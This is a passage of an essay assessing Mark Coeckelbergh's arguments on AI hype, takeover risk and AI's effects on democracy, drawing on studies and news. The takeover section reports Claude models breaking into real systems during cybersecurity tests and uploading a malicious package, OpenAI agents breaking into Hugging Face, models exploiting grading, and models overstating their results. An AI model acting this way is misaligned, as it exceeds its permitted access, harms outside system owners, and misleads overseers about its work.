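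The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people can only worry so much, so that one fear displaces another. They are weaker evidence about newsrooms and parliaments, where time is limited and a hearing on extinction may replace one on welfare algorithms. Reading a few headlines in a survey may also affect people differently from years of coverage. Coeckelbergh's complaint about Musk is about what editors choose to print, so the experiments don't refute it.

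However, his own interview with *El Mundo* is a small counterexample. The newspaper called him because of the pause letter, but its three pages covered disinformation, job losses and Italy's decision to block ChatGPT over data protection as well as the end of humanity. Three years later he told UNRIC that he is hopeful because more people now see the dangers of AI, and the alarming warnings presumably contributed to that awareness.

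### Is a takeover unlikely?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit the grading. At the same event Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it. *Forbes Australia* reported both warnings in *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

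Ball answers such warnings by saying that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. He has a point, since people who spend their lives on a technology tend to overrate it. But the suggestion that they are promoting a product doesn't fit everybody. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

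Whether such warnings are justified depends partly on what AI systems have done. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

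Coeckelbergh could fairly say that this supports him. People told the models to hack, people misconfigured the test, and a private company did it all without asking anyone. But the models entered strangers' systems when Anthropic did not want them to. OpenAI had a similar problem when its agents broke into Hugging Face. For a while, the owners did not have control either, and a demand to take control back from the tech bros "and not from AI" does not account for that.

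None of these incidents was a takeover, or close to one. The models were carrying out tasks that people had given them, and a reckless break-in is far from a permanent loss of human control. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating how likely one is to lead to the other. But the incidents do show that a system can cause this sort of trouble without being conscious or wanting power, so he can't rely on his doubts about conscious machines to argue that a takeover is unlikely. In 2023 he gave a different argument, that AI would not become a superintelligence, but it looks weaker now.

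### Corporate power either way

The third claim is much stronger. If companies can control very capable AI, they gain a great deal of power that no voter gave them, and if they can't, they are deciding for everyone else how much danger is acceptable. Public control is worth having in both cases, and Coeckelbergh doesn't need to play down existential risk to argue for it. The headline of a May 2023 El País interview, *La combinación de democracias débiles, capitalismo e IA es peligrosa* ("The combination of weak democracies, capitalism and AI is dangerous"), states his concern without mentioning superintelligence.

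Diéguez goes further and says why the elite spreads fear. His explanation fits a company head who says that AI could kill everyone and that only his company can be trusted to build it, but it doesn't fit the pause letter very well, because the letter asked the laboratories to stop.

A change of control would not by itself solve the technical problem. A publicly owned laboratory that made the same mistake with its test environment would probably have had the same break-ins, because democratic control doesn't make a model more careful. The best reason to take Coeckelbergh's question seriously is that it would matter more than ever if engineers solved the technical problem completely, since AI systems would then always do what their owners wanted.

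### What is left of the hype charge

In the 2023 *El Mundo* article, the computer scientist Óscar Cordón compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Simari said that AI systems could pass a medical exam but had only a simulacrum of intelligence. Remarks like these soon became dated. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour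 in March 2025.

It is no longer reasonable to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, as Coeckelbergh did in 2023, even if nobody has built it. His earlier, more modest position was that AI may end our world but something else matters more, and that is easier to defend.

Hype can also exaggerate what AI will do for people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Models have exaggerated their own results too. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they failed but overstated what they had achieved. Coeckelbergh's magic wand is a good image for this gap between hype and results. Even if a model can prove theorems, people still have to insulate houses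 and decide who pays for it.

His objection to inevitability also still holds, and fast progress may make it more important. METR's figures measure what models can do, but they don't determine how many to build or who should be allowed to run them. Companies choose their plans even when they present them as inevitable.

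## How AI undermines democracy, from lecture hall to newspaper

Coeckelbergh's warnings about AI and democracy start from the old idea that people who cannot tell what is true cannot govern themselves. Plato used this idea to argue against democracy. Coeckelbergh wants to keep democracy, so he argues for protecting what citizens know and how they come to know it. He has made this case in a November 2022 journal article, a March 2023 Oxford lecture, a 2024 book and the April 2026 *Knack* interview. Over that time, the argument became simpler and lost most of its qualifications.

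### Control over one's own beliefs

*Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (Coeckelbergh, 2022) is about epistemic agency, a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. On a "thin" conception of democracy, citizens vote every few years, and on a "thick" one they also discuss and dispute common questions. Coeckelbergh argues that both conceptions need epistemic agency. Someone brainwashed by a regime can still mark a ballot, but the vote no longer expresses their own view. The thick conception requires more, because people in a discussion have to be willing to change their minds.

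He describes several ways in which AI can weaken this control. The most familiar is fake news, which he thinks does worse than spread false beliefs. If any video may be fake, people stop trusting others and eventually their own eyes. They then depend on whoever has the tools to detect fakes, and those experts, companies or governments can claim the right to decide for everyone. His example is a 2019 video in which the American politician Nancy Pelosi seems to stammer drunkenly. It is a poor example of AI because ordinary editing was enough to make it.

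Campaigns can also influence beliefs directly. In 2016 Donald Trump's presidential campaign used Facebook data to target voters by personality type, with the help of the firm Cambridge Analytica. Recommender systems can create epistemic bubbles without anyone intending it, if they mostly show people what they already like. People in such a bubble hear few opposing views and have little reason to reconsider their own.

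Coeckelbergh worries that AI makes correlations so easy to get that people no longer look for causes. He illustrates this with Claire, a character he borrows from the philosopher Patrick Bondy. Claire grew up among white supremacists and shares their beliefs, but later learns that science does not support those beliefs. If AI keeps showing her that white people tend to be more successful in her society, she will find it harder to give up her old belief, even though nobody forces her to keep it. Coeckelbergh compares this to a supermarket that puts snacks near the checkout.

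Coeckelbergh does not claim to have shown that these things happen on a large scale. He cites studies in which internet users come across opposing views, and he stresses the words "if" and "in so far" in his argument. These caveats are honest, but they make his conclusion about bubbles rather modest. Few people would deny that AI harms democracy if it traps citizens in bubbles, and the dispute is mostly about whether it does.

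### What the Oxford audience heard

The abstract of the lecture, *Is AI bad for democracy?*, gives Cambridge Analytica and the Chinese government's use of AI as reasons for concern. In the lecture, Coeckelbergh (2023) left out the argument about fakes and self-doubt and focused on manipulation, statistics and bubbles. Claire was now the target of Trump's political advertising. He concluded that AI at least makes epistemic agency more difficult, and again conceded that research on bubbles was inconclusive.

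Coeckelbergh also told the audience twice that he was not so sure about the statistics argument and wanted to hear what they thought. He had reason to doubt it. He described ChatGPT, then less than four months old, as a product of statistics about which words occur together. But the way a chatbot produces a sentence doesn't determine what the sentence is about, and a chatbot can explain causes if asked. In the example of Claire, he also said that causal knowledge would show no causal link between skin colour and success. There is such a link where employers discriminate, though science doesn't support Claire's explanation that white people succeed because they are superior.

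He kept the argument anyway in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025), where it is one of three influences on belief. He now adds, however, that someone like Claire may look for other views and fail to find them.

### Freedom, equality and a room full of engineers

Coeckelbergh says on his page for *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024) that AI in its current form undermines principles that liberal democracies rest on, such as freedom and equality. He told UNRIC that huge differences in power between individual citizens and the big technology companies undermine equality, and that the surveillance tools now available compromise freedom.

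These arguments are less fragile than the one about belief. A company that knows a great deal about millions of people and isn't accountable to them has power over them even if it never changes their opinions. People who expect to be watched may keep quiet even when they know what is true.

In the book, Coeckelbergh also argues that democracy needs more than well-informed citizens. Justin Ahn of Stanford University reviewed the book in *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants "Democratic AI" to Build a Common World*, which returns repeatedly to the bonds between citizens. Ahn quotes Coeckelbergh's complaint that public opinion is becoming "a collection of private opinions". On this view, people who read only their own personalised news could be well informed and still lack those bonds.

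In May 2023, before his book came out, Coeckelbergh spoke to a full room of engineering students in Barcelona. He then told El País that democracy was already vulnerable, because voting and majorities are not enough and people lack the education that real democracy needs. AI adds to this weakness. He said a few people profit while the rest of us are "milked" for our data, and complained that citizens had had no say in the rules politicians were making for AI. This account puts less blame on AI than the book's title does, since a healthier democracy might cope with the same technology.

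### Arendt in four sentences

When Hulstaert later interviewed him for *Knack*, Coeckelbergh made the argument in a few lines. He argued that democracy needs informed citizens, shared facts and a public space where people can talk to each other. That foundation weakens if citizens no longer know for certain what is true, and the German-Jewish political thinker Hannah Arendt had already warned that this can be a breeding ground for totalitarianism. He left out Claire, the statistics and the doubts about bubbles. The fear of fakes, which he had left out at Oxford, was now central.

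Coeckelbergh cites Arendt nearly every time, but to make different points. The 2022 article cites her observation that totalitarian regimes maintain a fictitious world through constant lying. At Oxford he mentioned her in connection with loneliness. In Barcelona he cited her on bureaucracies in which nobody is responsible, and said these lead to horrors. The *Knack* version is closest to *LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025), an article on large language models. That article quotes her remark that the ideal subject of totalitarian rule is not the convinced Nazi or Communist, but someone for whom the difference between fact and fiction no longer exists.

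That remark comes from a chapter on ideology and terror, in which Arendt describes people who have lost contact with one another as well as with reality. The magazine version mentions the confusion about reality but leaves out the isolation and terror, which makes the path from fake videos to totalitarianism look more direct than her book suggests. The Oxford lecture was closer to Arendt's account because it briefly mentioned loneliness.

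The short version also merges two opposite problems. In the 2025 article, Coeckelbergh notes that fakes leave people with too little certainty and bubbles leave them with too much. So teaching people to doubt what they read may help someone in a bubble, but it could make things worse for someone who already believes nothing.

### What the experiments found

Direct manipulation is the easiest part of the argument to test, and two large studies of it appeared in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it in how to argue increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. The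 methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real campaigns. About two months before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

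These results support Coeckelbergh's worry that AI can change political beliefs, but not his account of how it does so. Cambridge Analytica stood for the use of secret knowledge about each voter's personality, whereas personalisation mattered least here. The chatbots persuaded mostly by presenting a lot of information. People who change their minds after hearing reasons are exercising epistemic agency, as Coeckelbergh wants citizens to do. However, some of the information was false, and the people talking to the chatbots had little chance to check it.

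It is also easier for a chatbot to persuade people in an experiment than in an election. Participants had agreed to the conversation, whereas real voters can close the window, and a rival campaign can run a chatbot too. But the models tested were from 2025 or earlier, and a company could make an assistant that people already use every day try to persuade them.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to inform their choice around the 2024 election. They also randomly assigned 2,858 people to research political questions with a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by about the same amount. This is evidence against the claim that AI is already leaving citizens unable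 to tell what is true, at least when nobody has told the chatbot to mislead them.

The evidence on bubbles is mixed. During the 2020 American election, Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on their political attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect on X. They randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on made people's opinions more conservative on some subjects, including the war in Ukraine, but switching it off did not move them back, partly because users kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

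The X experiment is consistent with Coeckelbergh's remark to UNRIC that Elon Musk "really seems to push some narratives rather than others" on the platform, though it doesn't show that Musk intended the effect. It shows that whoever runs a feed can shift opinions without confusing anyone about what is true, which is a better reason to be concerned about power than the fear of fakes.

### Technofascism

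Musk's platform was one of Coeckelbergh's reasons for writing *Technofascism* (Coeckelbergh, 2026), published in *AI & Society* in January 2026. Using classic works on fascism, authoritarianism and totalitarianism, he argues that today's digital technologies, the way people govern them and their political context "mirror features of fascism". The article ends with a call to resist.

Coeckelbergh told *Knack* that companies as well as states now carry out surveillance, and that they steer and sell the behaviour they observe. He said that social media stir up "us against them" thinking and that propaganda has become more targeted and less visible. He also said that people hand decisions to technical systems, which gain an authority that bureaucracies used to have. In his view, political power and big technology companies have become intertwined, and firms such as Palantir add a new militarism.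 He said that fortunately we are not yet living in a complete nightmare, but that these tendencies are clearly visible.

In Coeckelbergh's view, technofascism needs no open coercion because pleasure, convenience and automation discipline people instead. He drew on the German philosopher Herbert Marcuse, who argued in the 1960s that consumer capitalism creates false needs and leaves people with only the feeling of choice. Coeckelbergh thinks AI strengthens this mechanism because its influence feels like one's own decision.

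This may describe well how people come to depend on a technology, but "fascism" is an odd name for it, because street violence and terror were central to the historical movements. A society that controls people through comfort is closer to what Marcuse described, and he was writing about prosperous democracies. Coeckelbergh's own example, AI systems that support immigration enforcement in the United States with little transparency, involves open coercion rather than comfort.

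The political scientist Anton Shekhovtsov shares the alarm but considers the word misleading. In *Worse than Fascism* (Shekhovtsov, 2026) he prefers "techno-oligarchy", which he regards as a break with nearly all modern political traditions and as potentially more dangerous than fascism. He fears that people who misunderstand the threat will resist it less effectively. Kremers (2026) makes a related complaint about Rainer Mühlhoff's bestseller in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt* ("Why Rainer Mühlhoff's AI fascism thesis does not convince"). Kremers says that grouping libertarians who want less government with reactionaries who want a different kind doesn't explain why the technology elite is moving to the right. Scholars who use the term are cautious about it too, and the journal issue *Technofascism* (Mämecke, 2026) is meant to test its limits.

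Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that he uses the word in a deliberately rhetorical way, to shake people awake. This partly answers the objection, since a warning doesn't have to be a precise definition. But Shekhovtsov's objection is partly about the warning itself, because people who watch for uniforms and marches may overlook a company that makes life easier. Coeckelbergh's admission also fits poorly with the journal article, which presents the resemblance to fascism as a finding from the scholarly literature. And it sits a little awkwardly with his article on language models, where he worries about a public sphere in which the best rhetoric wins.

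### Who should build it, and for whom

Coeckelbergh's main remedy is democratic control. Governments usually call experts together when a new technology arrives and send them home afterwards. In the Pondering AI podcast episode *The Philosophy of AI with Dr. Mark Coeckelbergh*, he called instead for permanent institutions in which experts advise and citizens take part in decisions. According to Ahn, the book divides the work differently, with citizens defining the common good and experts putting it into practice.

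Ahn reviews the book mostly favourably but finds this division incomplete, and Coeckelbergh acknowledges that it needs more work. Goals and means are hard to separate. For example, a seemingly technical decision about how a feed ranks posts affects which opinions people hear. Ahn also notes that Coeckelbergh mentions platform cooperatives and public ownership of infrastructure without endorsing any economic model. This is a large gap, because if the problem is that a few companies own the technology, the solution depends mostly on who should own it.

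In 2023 Coeckelbergh told Criado that Europeans depend on software from Silicon Valley and that individual countries can do little against such large companies. By 2026 he wanted Europe to build its own technology, get rid of its "inferiority complex" and invest more than the European Commission does now. He added that the products have to be good enough to be a credible alternative. European ownership would reduce the dependence on American billionaires, but it wouldn't by itself give citizens any more control, because European companies can sell their users' attention just as easily.

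His demand for ethics from the start of design is harder to define. Asked what ethical AI is, he replied that we don't quite know yet. In the 2022 article he had suggested changing social media algorithms so that they disrupt bubbles, and a later experiment gives some support to the general idea. For ten days during the 2024 American campaign, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to re-rank the feeds of 1,256 people on X, with a language model to identify hostile partisan posts. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The change was small, but it required no new law and no help from the company. The experiment also raises his question about who decides, in this case which posts count as hostile.

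Coeckelbergh refuses to sort AI companies into good and bad. Hulstaert asked him about Anthropic, which had reportedly declined on ethical grounds to give the Pentagon full access to its technology. OpenAI then took over the contract. Coeckelbergh replied that militaries had also used Anthropic's technology, for instance to select targets in Venezuela and Iran, and that the company had trained its model on copyrighted material from his books without his permission. He added that taking an ethical position is often also strategic.

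Even if all of this is true, the refusal may still have been the better decision. The case is also harder for his view than he let on, because a private company set limits on what the armed forces of an elected government could do. He usually objects to that kind of unelected power, though he might welcome how it was used here. He would presumably answer that parliaments should set such limits, so that nobody has to rely on companies to act ethically.

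### The Habermas Machine

AI might also help citizens deliberate. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested this in a 2024 *Science* paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions should come from open, reasoned discussion.

Over the whole project, 5,734 people in Britain worked in small groups on divisive political questions. Each person wrote down an opinion. The system drafted several statements for the group, predicted how each member would rank them, and returned the one most likely to win broad support. Members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The revised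 statements gave weight to minority criticism rather than simply repeating the majority view.

This looks like the "democratic AI" that Coeckelbergh asks for, because it exposes people to other views and helps them find something to share. But the members of a group never have to talk to each other, since each writes to the machine and reads what comes back. For someone who thinks of democracy as building a common world, that is a considerable loss, even if everybody likes the final statement.

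Coeckelbergh's 2026 reply with Spang, which he lists as "A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes", raises a different problem. A group discussing rent control might include one tenant who could lose her home and four people who own theirs. A statement that all five can accept may treat her objection as one opinion among five, although she has far more to lose. Giving her objection more weight seems fair, but people can exaggerate what they have at stake, and the owners may say that their savings are in their houses. Somebody would have to decide how much each person has at stake before the machine could take that into account.
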